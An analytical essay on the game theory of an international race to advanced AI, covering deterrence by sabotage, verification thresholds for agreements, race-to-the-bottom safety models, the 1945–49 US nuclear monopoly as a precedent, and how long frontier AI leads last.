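A January 2026 article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls the belief that deterrence will save us a delusion. It argues that the advantage of being first is large enough to turn a standoff into a race. According to the article, nobody in a normal market would build a product with a 50 per cent chance of exploding, but in the race to AGI everyone shares the danger and only the winner gets the prize. Each government therefore accepts the danger and tries to launch an unsafe system before the other can. The article calls this situation the "suicide region", which Tan (2025) derives from a formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

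This argument gives each government only two choices, to race or to lose. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang add a third, which is to stop the other side's project. If China can reliably sabotage an American project, the United States gains little by racing, and China can decline to race without accepting defeat. The Lowy argument is stronger if sabotage is unreliable, because a state might then hope to finish before its rivals could react, especially if it believed it was weeks from winning. The Lowy article also attacks the idea that more chips and bigger models will bring stability, but MAIM depends on those chips being vulnerable.

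### What deterrence concedes to the futility argument

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept McGinnis's premises that governments want dangerous AI abilities, distrust each other, and won't keep a promise that nobody can enforce. They also leave in place most of the competition Vinge described. A state may keep improving its software and drones as long as it doesn't bid for dominance.

Hendrycks and his co-authors deny that the leader in the race to build advanced AI will be free to finish, because rivals can threaten to sabotage its project. They therefore have to reject McGinnis's claim that anyone could develop advanced AI in a garage, since a state can't sabotage a project it can't find. MIRI's proposed treaty also depends on states being able to find AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja even hope that deterrence will lead to a treaty, since governments are unlikely to build an inspection system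 without a strong reason, and fear of sabotage might give them one. MIRI would start with the agreement, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors would start with threats, which a government can make alone.

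## When does a first-mover advantage make restraint unstable?

Hendrycks and his co-authors turned to threats because they did not expect governments to keep a promise to stop. A government deciding whether to keep such a promise has to weigh what it would gain by cheating, what it would lose if it alone held back, and how likely a disaster is. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, provides a way to consider these factors together. It also helps explain how McGinnis and MIRI can reach opposite conclusions about the same competition.

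### Two games that are easy to confuse

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to both racing. In an assurance game, each side races only if it expects the other to race. Writers on AI also call this game a trust dilemma or a stag hunt.

A modest change in the numbers can turn one game into the other. The following figures are illustrative. Two countries each decide whether to race for an advanced AI system or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. If only one races, there is a disaster with probability q, in which case everyone loses D = 90. Otherwise, the country that raced gains a first-mover advantage of A = 10 and the other loses B = 20. If both race, each loses C = 2 through the expense of a contest that leaves them level, and the probability of disaster is r.

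| Outcome for one country | Formula | q = 0.05, r = 0.10 | q = 0.15, r = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | A(1 − q) − qD | +5 | −5 |
| It holds back alone | −B(1 − q) − qD | −23.5 | −30.5 |
| Both race | −C − rD | −11 | −20 |

With the lower risks, a country can gain 5 by racing if its rival holds back. If the rival races, the country loses 11 by racing and 23.5 by holding back. Racing is therefore better whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both race and end up at −11, when they could have had 0 by both holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is roughly how McGinnis saw the problem.

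With the higher risks, a country that races while its rival holds back loses 5, so a country that trusts its rival to hold back will do the same. If it expects the rival to race, it will still race, because racing gives it −20 and holding back gives it −30.5. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable, and the countries need a way to reach mutual restraint, which is the better outcome.

The game becomes an assurance game when the expected gain from racing alone falls to zero. This happens when the chance of disaster, q, reaches A/(A + D), where A is the benefit of winning and D is the harm from disaster. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, derives the same rule. In this example, disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, so the threshold is 10/(10 + 90), or 10 per cent. If disaster were 99 times as bad, the threshold would be 1 per cent.

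The loss from coming second, B, does not appear in this formula. The warning that a rival's victory would be terrible is therefore a reason to race only against a rival that is still racing.

The size of the prize matters. With everything else the same, raising A to 100, as a decisive lead might, would move the switch from 10 per cent to about 53 per cent. One reader of the LessWrong essay pointed out that a leader who takes superintelligence seriously might see it as the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever. Someone who values winning that highly could accept a very high risk.

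A third possibility is a game of Chicken, in which each country would like to race alone but would do better to hold back if its rival raced. This would arise if a mutual race in the low-risk case raised the chance of disaster above about 24 per cent.

### How much cheating an agreement can survive

Inspections can deter cheating in a prisoner's dilemma by reducing the expected gain from it. Suppose inspectors catch a cheating country with probability m, and the other country then starts racing too. In the low-risk case, the cheating country gains 5 if undetected and loses 11 if caught, so its expected gain is 5 − 16m. This falls to zero when m reaches 5/16, or about 31 per cent.

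With A at 100, undetected cheating is worth 90.5 and inspectors have to catch about 89 per cent of violations. So an agreement could work with inspectors who miss two violations in three if being first brings a modest edge, but not if it brings a decisive lead. Inspectors determined to miss almost nothing may accuse the innocent, and a false alarm could start the race the agreement was meant to prevent.

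This arithmetic assumes that the victim responds, which it might not. In Dodge and Hochberg's example of Germany after Versailles, other governments knew about the cheating and did little. If a country responded to only half of the violations it discovered, the required detection rate in the first case would double to about 63 per cent, and in the second case even detecting every violation would not be enough.

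It also assumes that inspectors catch the cheat early, before it gains a useful lead. Extra penalties lower the required rates. If sanctions or sabotage reduce a cheat's payoff by another 20, the rates fall to roughly 14 and 74 per cent. This is one reason to combine MIRI's treaty with some of the threats that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe.

In an assurance game, neither side wants to cheat a partner that holds back, so restraint depends on each side's confidence that the other will hold back. In the high-risk case, a country should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 68 per cent chance that its rival will do so. Doubling B, the loss from being left behind, raises that threshold to about 85 per cent. The fear of coming second can easily make restraint fail by leading each side to demand too much proof, although it cannot turn the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

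### The Manhattan Trap

The usual argument for an American race is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this for the sake of argument, along with the assumption that governments are well informed, rational and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that anyone who believes all this should want to avoid a race.

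Their first reason is the risk of war. Like Hendrycks and his co-authors, they think a rival might attack a project that threatened its nuclear deterrent, perhaps with a limited strike on data centres or chip factories, hoping the war would not escalate.

The second is loss of control. A decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in ability, and developers would find it hardest to keep control during such a leap. A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces would also be dangerous to its owner. If Katzke and Futerman are right, A and q tend to rise together, so a pessimist who raises the value of winning to 100 should also raise the risk above 5 per cent.

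They also think a successful project would concentrate power at home. Whoever controlled the system could escape a democracy's checks on its leaders, and a race would encourage them to build it quickly and in secret.

Katzke and Futerman conclude from these dangers that the competition is a trust dilemma. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore prefers mutual restraint to racing alone, but would rather race than be left behind.

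Katzke and Futerman infer that verification need not be perfect, because restraint is worth so much more than racing that a state can tolerate some doubt. On their numbers, a state should hold back if there is even a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. The worked example above is the same kind of game, but it required a 68 per cent chance. The thresholds differ mainly because Katzke and Futerman treat being left behind as only slightly worse than a mutual race. A government would disagree with that assumption if it expected to be at the winner's mercy if left behind, but thought it had a decent chance of winning.

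In another of their examples, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build the system, which it considers as bad as losing control. Even a government concerned only with survival would therefore go ahead. To change that, an agreement would have to reduce the chance of China building the system to below 10 per cent, which is difficult but doesn't require certainty that China will comply.

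Katzke and Futerman direct their argument at people who believe in a decisive lead, and it is much weaker against Vinge's point about small advances. They concede that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because civil and military uses are hard to tell apart. They are more hopeful about arms control for superintelligence, since a project to build it would stand out from ordinary AI work and no economy would yet depend on it.

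Katzke and Futerman are also hopeful about enforcement. MIRI's draft would permit attacks on a country that defied the agreement, but they think governments that understood the danger would hardly need the threat. That follows only if every government able to build the system understands the danger.

### When every step pays

A model with a single choice between racing and stopping leaves out the years of profitable work before any superintelligence. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), first analyses a single choice and then a game in which two countries choose repeatedly.

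In the one-off game, each country develops AGI either at a normal pace or faster, with less attention to risk. One of them is certain to succeed. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss. A country that accelerates alone improves its chance of being first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if that improvement, multiplied by the difference in value between first and second prize, exceeds the shared loss. For example, if accelerating raises the chance from 50 to 80 per cent and the difference between the prizes is 10, the improvement is worth 3. If the shared loss is greater than 3, the game is instead an assurance game.

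Restraint here means developing AGI more carefully. Neither country can decide that nobody should build it, so the result is more relevant to an agreement on safety standards than to relinquishment.

In the repeated game, AGI might arrive in any round. Until it does, both countries earn something from the AI they already have. If a country that accelerates alone earns more in the meantime than it would at the normal pace, restraint is harder to sustain. Suppose it earns an extra 1 per round, and AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round. The bonus then lasts for nine rounds on average, and the shared cost has to exceed 12 instead of 3 for restraint to hold.

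This puts Vinge's argument into mathematical form. Two governments could both regard AGI as a terrible gamble and still be unable to slow down.

Restraint can also hold when two countries choose their pace repeatedly and can watch each other. They can agree to keep to the normal pace and to accelerate permanently if either breaks the agreement. Abraham and colleagues show that this threat can sustain restraint if AGI is likely to be distant and both countries earn more at the normal pace than when both accelerate. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because a country that thinks it may win this year has little reason to worry about retaliation next year. An agreement that has held for a decade could therefore fail shortly before AGI arrives, when restraint matters most.

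### A leader and a laggard

The RAND report models two identical countries, but real competitors differ. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a front-runner and a laggard. In this model, a state that races accepts a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins, while a state that pauses works slowly enough to eliminate the danger and might still win.

Their formulas show how bad a catastrophe has to be before self-interest favours a pause. When two states are evenly matched, the winner takes the whole prize, and there is little uncertainty about who will win, both race if catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those figures, they are in an assurance game. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of winning, the thresholds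 fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, so a smaller first-mover advantage makes a pause easier to reach.

In an uneven race, the leader may pause while the laggard races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Suppose the leader would win 95 per cent of the time if both paused. It has little to gain by taking risks, so it pauses. The laggard can then raise its chance of winning from about 5 per cent to 19 per cent by racing, and will do so unless catastrophe is nearly four times as bad as victory is good. This gives some support to McGinnis's fear of hold-outs, but only if the laggard has a realistic chance of building the system.

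Roussel and colleagues think that the conditions for a moratorium may be closer than most people assume, because concern about AI is rising. They cite opinion polls, expert statements and the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries signed in 2023. This evidence is weaker than their mathematics. A government gives up very little by signing a declaration, and its signature doesn't show how much it would give up to avoid a disaster. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

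### How carefully the racers build

Some races are more dangerous than others, even if nobody will stop. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines how much safety competing teams would give up to finish first.

In the model, each team's ability to build AI is drawn at random between zero and a maximum, and the team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, there is a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus "enmity" if another team's AI works. Enmity is a number between 0 and 1, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

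The higher the maximum ability, the more skill matters relative to taking risks. When it is low, a team can easily make up for lower ability by cutting corners. The percentages below come from putting sample numbers into the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum ability | Disaster risk if no team knows any team's ability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows everyone's |
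|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually make a disaster more likely. Each team is then less likely to win, so it has less to lose from a risk that matters only if it wins. Less enmity between teams lowers the risk, as does technology where success depends more on skill than on recklessness. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, setting up joint projects and researching approaches where cutting corners brings little benefit.

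Surprisingly, knowing more about the teams' abilities makes the race more dangerous. A leader that knows its rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead, while one that knows its rival is far behind can be more careful. On average, the added risk from close races outweighs the reduced risk from large leads. Teams take the fewest risks when they know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own.

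This result is a stronger argument against publishing how well each country's best system performs during a race than against treaties that depend on inspection. The teams in the model can't agree to stop, so they learn only how close the race is. Under a treaty, inspectors can confirm that a country's rival has no project, which gives that country a reason to relax.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) later qualified this finding in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which models states racing for a powerful military technology that could cause a disaster for all of them. Information about rivals can make the race safer or more dangerous, because states compete less when they discover they are far apart but have more reason to cut corners when they discover they are close. They also find that a race is usually more dangerous if a small lead in performance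 greatly improves the chance of victory.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford and colleagues, considers when a lagging country will use a technology before anyone has learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging country is not very capable, that country waits unless it catches up with the leader. A lagging country is therefore dangerous when it is both capable and very hostile. An isolated state with few chips may be hostile enough but lack the capability.

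*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that a disaster is no worse for a team than losing to a rival it regards with maximum enmity, which favours recklessness. Roussel and colleagues drop this limit on how bad a disaster can be, so a pause can be stable in their model. Someone who thinks that human extinction is far worse than losing to China should not take the percentages in the table as a forecast.

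### An experiment with 338 people

These models assume that players calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338.

Each participant played a company competing with one other company. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

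A winner who had taken risks could then lose everything earned in the race, with no harm to anyone else. The chance of this loss rose with the share of Unsafe rounds, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The design follows an earlier model by Han and colleagues, *To regulate or not* (2019), in which safe development is slower and more expensive and the danger falls on the player who takes the risk.

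Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and both failed. People facing a 90 per cent maximum risk did not play more safely than people facing 60 per cent, and a separate test of their willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, differed from the others. The test statistics point to more Unsafe play in that group, although one figure caption gives the opposite direction.

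The clearest of the other patterns was that people copied their opponents. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when the opponent had just chosen it. Each choice depended on everything that had happened before, so this association does not prove that one risky move caused the next.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. In the fullest analysis, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often when both players had just chosen Safe, but the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). It was not significant when the researchers left out each player's first move. In a simpler analysis, the relationship was slightly negative.

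The rules help explain why people took risks even when the maximum risk was 90 per cent. In a nine-round race against a rival who always played Safe, one Unsafe round was enough to win the whole prize and carried only a 10 per cent chance of losing it. The expected payoff was about 99 units, compared with 59 if both always played Safe. This is an extreme case of the decisive race that Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn about. People might have been much more cautious if a half-step lead had brought only a slightly larger share of the market.

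The experiment provides little evidence about catastrophe, because a reckless player risked only their own earnings. But it suggests that people respond more to what a rival has just done than to a stated risk. If officials behave similarly, one visible breach of an agreement could lead to others faster than we would predict from the payoffs alone.

### When governments disagree about the danger

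The two-country models above assume that both sides see the same risk. More than any other assumption, this one makes restraint look easy once the danger is large. Abraham and colleagues build it into their game and conclude that cooperation needs a shared assessment of the danger. Roussel and colleagues treat the harm from a catastrophe as a fact about the world and leave differing beliefs to future work.

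In the worked example, one confident government is enough to produce a race that the other considers a disaster. If one government believes the lower risk estimates and the other believes the higher ones, the confident government does better by racing, whatever its rival does. The worried government would like both to stop, but it can see that its rival will race. It therefore races too, because it expects −20 from racing and −30.5 from stopping alone.

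*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) links this to the "unilateralist's curse", the tendency for the least cautious member of a group to decide the outcome when any member can act alone. It cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those programs could not afford to train a leading model today, which leaves far fewer actors whose opinion matters, but any one of them could still decide the outcome by acting alone.

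The LessWrong essay is more optimistic, because several heads of leading AI companies have acknowledged the danger. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. The essay argues that this is high enough for cooperation to be in their interest.

But a leader may think that AI is dangerous mainly in other people's hands. Suppose each government puts the risk from its own project at 5 per cent and the risk from its rival's at 15. Each then expects to gain 5 by racing alone and to lose 30.5 by holding back alone. They are in a prisoner's dilemma even though both think AI is dangerous. So we can't tell whether a leader would stop building AI just from their admission that it might kill everyone.

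Verification can partly make up for such disagreements. A confident government that expects to gain 5 if it cheats undetected, and to lose 11 if its rival finds out, will still keep the agreement when the chance of detection is above 31 per cent. But it must first sign the agreement and accept inspections to prevent a danger it thinks is small. Evidence that changes its mind about the risk could help as much as better detection.

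### The Baruch Plan and the problem of going first

Even two governments that both prefer restraint have to decide who acts first. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, offered to give them up. Its delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that June.

An international authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could endanger world security, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. It would license and inspect the rest, and promote peaceful uses. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

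Inspection and control were to start first. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only when the whole system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Governments would ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months, then work out how to check on each other.

Each plan required one side to hold back alone for a time. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own program while the United States still had the bomb. If the United States then delayed the last step, the Soviet Union would have been left with the worst outcome in the table. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its weapons with no way of knowing whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. Both governments could sincerely have preferred a world without nuclear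 weapons and still rejected the other's timetable.

The American offer would also have left the United States with an advantage under any timetable. Its scientists would still have known how to build a bomb after the last one was gone, while Soviet scientists would have had to stop before they had proved that they could. The country or company leading in AI at the time of a halt would have a similar advantage, since its engineers would keep their experience even if it deleted its best models.

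At the end of December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then stalled in the Security Council. The order of the steps was central to the dispute, but a better order might not have saved the plan. Stalin's government was already working hard on a bomb and was reluctant to let foreign inspectors into a closed country, which suggests that at least the Soviet side faced a prisoner's dilemma.

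Zaidi and Dafoe studied the attempts at international control between 1944 and 1951. They conclude that radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens human survival, but warn that this support can be tenuous and cynical. They also think policymaking in such a period may look more like muddling through than grand strategy, which is a good reason not to expect governments to behave like the players in a game-theory model.

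Countries can reduce the risk of going first by dividing an agreement into small steps that both sides take together. If one country takes a step and its rival does not, the first can stop, having lost only a little. This works well for missiles or warheads, which governments can scrap a few at a time. It works less well if a decisive lead is close, because the country that breaks the agreement may need only one more advance to gain it.

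## What was being first worth with the bomb, and what is it worth with AI?

How good inspectors need to be depends on how much a cheat would gain by finishing first, and writers on AI usually assume a value for that gain. The bomb offers one complete case of a state finishing first. The United States tested a nuclear weapon in July 1945 and was the only state to have one until the Soviet Union tested its own 49 months later, in August 1949.

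### Four years alone with the bomb

The American monopoly began with very few weapons. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the official totals, which rise from two in 1945 to 170 in 1949. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher numbers for every year, but they grow almost as slowly at first.

| Year | Official total | Gartner's total | Events |
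|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | Baruch Plan |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | Rigged election secures communist rule in Poland |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | Communist coup in Czechoslovakia; Berlin blockade begins |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | Blockade ends; first Soviet test |

Even these small totals overstate how ready the United States was. In the spring of 1947 it probably had parts for about seven bombs, and none were assembled. By the official count, it added 120 of the 170 weapons in 1949, the year the monopoly ended. The arsenal peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013). So the United States had the fewest bombs when it had no nuclear rival, and by the time it had tens of thousands, the Soviet Union could retaliate.

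The monopoly gained the United States little in Eastern Europe. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, went to the September 1945 London conference hoping that the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, joked about the bomb and made no concessions on Romania or Bulgaria, and the conference ended without agreement. By early 1948 communists also controlled Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia.

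In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the land routes to the western half of Berlin. President Harry Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, the type that had bombed Hiroshima, although these aircraft could not carry atomic weapons. The bomb had not deterred Stalin from starting the blockade. An airlift defeated it by supplying the city until he gave up in May 1949. But Stalin never ordered his forces to shoot down the transport planes, perhaps partly because he feared war with a nuclear power.

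The historian David Holloway reached a similar judgement about the whole period in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). He thought the American monopoly probably made the Soviet Union more careful about using force. It also made Soviet leaders less willing to compromise, because they did not want to look intimidated.

The monopoly was more useful for protecting what the United States and its allies already had. American forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.6 million in 1947, while a large Soviet army stayed in central Europe. The bomb made it easier for the United States to sign the North Atlantic Treaty in April 1949 and promise to defend Western Europe.

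### Why Washington let the monopoly end

A country with a temporary monopoly could try to make it permanent by attacking any country close to ending it. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, argued in 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy the atomic weapons program of any country that started one, unless that country was a firm ally. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control.

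Truman's government never tried either, partly because an attack might well have failed. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent but would not make the country surrender. Soviet troops could still have overrun much of Western Europe. NSC-68, a government strategy paper of April 1950, rejected preventive war on similar grounds and added that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

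Officials also thought they had more time. In the summer of 1949 the CIA judged that the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. Some of the loudest calls for preventive war came after the Soviet test, when war could no longer preserve the monopoly.

The United States therefore did not meet two conditions for a decisive lead. It did not have enough bombs to disarm the Soviet Union without unacceptable losses, and its leaders did not want to start another war. Advocates of a race to superintelligence have to claim that AI would meet the first condition. They seldom discuss the second, but as Branwen warned, a government that would not use its lead against a rival would be waiting for the rival to catch up.

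### Can nuclear weapons force concessions?

Two groups of political scientists disagree about whether nuclear weapons help a state coerce others. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, in a 2013 article and in *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), studied demands backed by military threats. Their article covered more than 200 attempts between 1918 and 2001 to make another state give something up or change its behaviour. Nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than others. Sechser and Fuhrmann explain that a threat to destroy a city over a border dispute is hard to believe, because the attacker would lose far more by carrying it out than the territory is worth. They accept that nuclear weapons are good at deterring attacks.

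Matthew Kroenig found in 2013 that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to get its way in a crisis. He argues that a state with more warheads expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, and can therefore run a greater risk of one.

Kroenig compared only crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so his result is not direct evidence of what a monopoly is worth. Sechser and Fuhrmann's cases include many threats against countries without nuclear weapons, which is closer to the situation from 1945 to 1949. But their cases may leave out some successes, because a country that is frightened enough will give way before anyone threatens it, and such concessions leave little evidence. Sechser and Fuhrmann did try to correct for this.

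If they are right, the bomb was a poor tool of coercion mainly because it was too destructive for ordinary demands. AI may not have this limitation. A government with better AI could repeatedly read a rival's messages or disable a radar network without killing anyone. This advantage might be easier to use than a nuclear monopoly, even if it were much smaller.

### How long an AI lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for about a year until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead then changed hands 17 times. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, and the second-longest, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

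This has continued. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. On 11 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported there that Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 two days earlier and that it scored 174 against Astra's 169. By 18 November, Google had released three more models and OpenAI two, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

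Some of these leads are uncertain. Bogaart and colleagues put the probability that Astra was really more capable than Opus 5.5 at 72 per cent. A model stays ahead for seven weeks, but its maker can lead for longer, because the model that overtakes it may come from the same company.

Countries have held their positions for much longer than companies have. American companies have kept overtaking each other, but Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

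Open-weight models also show how quickly others catch up, because no company can withdraw them once they are published. The table lists these lags beside the gap between countries.

| Comparison | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight behind closed models, general ability, October 2025 | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| The same, from January to May 2026 | About 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed models, cyber ability, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months | UK AI Security Institute |
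| The same, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | UK AI Security Institute |
| The same, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese behind American models, general ability, since 2023 | 7 months on average | Epoch AI |

Epoch AI's figures for open-weight models come from several short analyses collected in *Open-weight models*. The four-month gap amounted to 8 points on the index, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

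The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave models 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and allowed five attempts at each (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

AISI also let models attack simulated computer networks. One attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI treats this longer lag as weaker evidence because it is based on few networks. The networks also had no human defenders, so neither test shows how a model would do against a well-protected target.

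The true lags may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, compared public tests with private ones that developers could not have prepared for, and concluded that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautioned that the open models in the private tests may have run on outside companies' computers, which sometimes makes them perform worse.

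GLM-5.2 had matched models released before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. AISI's researchers warned that open models might not repeat those jumps on the same schedule. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, and found it far behind the leading American models at attacking software.

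Tests of released models also don't cover what companies hold back. OpenAI offers its strongest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, only to approved customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. If companies increasingly restrict their best systems this way, outsiders will learn less from public rankings about who is ahead.

Even with these corrections, followers in AI have been much faster than the Soviet Union was with the bomb. A seven-month lag is about a seventh of the 49 months that the American monopoly lasted, and a lag twice as long would still be less than a third.

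### What a few months are worth

A short lead is easiest to value in computer security. PYMNTS reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. An attacker who had this model first could have used those flaws until somebody repaired them. A defender could use that time to repair them, and AISI describes the lag in open-weight models as preparation time for defenders.

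But fixes also help attackers who are behind. Software developers usually publish a fix before it reaches every user, and the fix shows where the flaw was. Epoch's researchers took Firefox fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users, and gave them to the open-weight model GLM-5.3. Bogaart and colleagues report that the model worked out how to attack six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each and without human help. It could not do the same to Google's Chrome. A follower can therefore gain from the leader's discoveries even if its own model could not have made them.

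Such an advantage is valuable but temporary, though some gains could outlast it. For example, a spy agency that broke into a rival's networks during those months might stay inside for years. This fits Vinge's version of first-mover advantage better than Miller's.

The distribution of chips looks more like the nuclear monopoly. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. A rival whose models are only seven months behind can still have the capacity to run far fewer copies at once. If military or scientific work comes to depend on millions of copies working together, measuring the American lead only in months will understate it, much as the date of the first Soviet test doesn't show how small the Soviet arsenal was in 1949.

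### Does AI research now speed itself up?

A short lead could still become decisive if AI research sped itself up in the way Good described. AI companies report that their models already help with that research. The figures in the table are taken from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper by economists and AI researchers. Nearly all of them originated with the companies or with people estimating their own productivity, so the table marks who produced each one.

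| Measure | Result | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster Anthropic's staff say Claude makes them | About 4 times | Self-reported by staff |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | Up about 8 times | Anthropic's own count |
| Choices about research in which Claude beat human researchers | 64% in April 2026, against 50% for 2025 models | Anthropic's own test |
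| Share of OpenAI's research compute that runs AI for internal coding | Up 100-fold in six months | OpenAI's own figure |
| How much faster technical workers say AI makes them | 1.4 to 2 times | Self-reported, in a survey by the testing organisation METR |

None of these results measures the speed of AI progress. An engineer who merges eight times as much code has not necessarily made eight times as many discoveries, and some of the extra code may be trivial. The test of research choices is more relevant, but researchers also have to run the experiment and notice when it has gone wrong. On current tests, models often beat people given 8 to 40 hours to make a program run better, but they still fail most complex debugging problems.

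Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI would produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress would keep getting faster even if companies stopped adding researchers and chips. That happens if the product of three numbers is greater than one:

1. The return to research: how much faster algorithms improve, in the long run, for each extra 1 per cent of research effort.
2. The help that AI gives: how much research effort rises when models improve by one ECI point.
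3. The effect of better algorithms on ability, in ECI points.

For the first number they use 1, because algorithms and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. For the third they use 6.5, which means a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about seven ECI points. The second number then has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so a model one point better than the last would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

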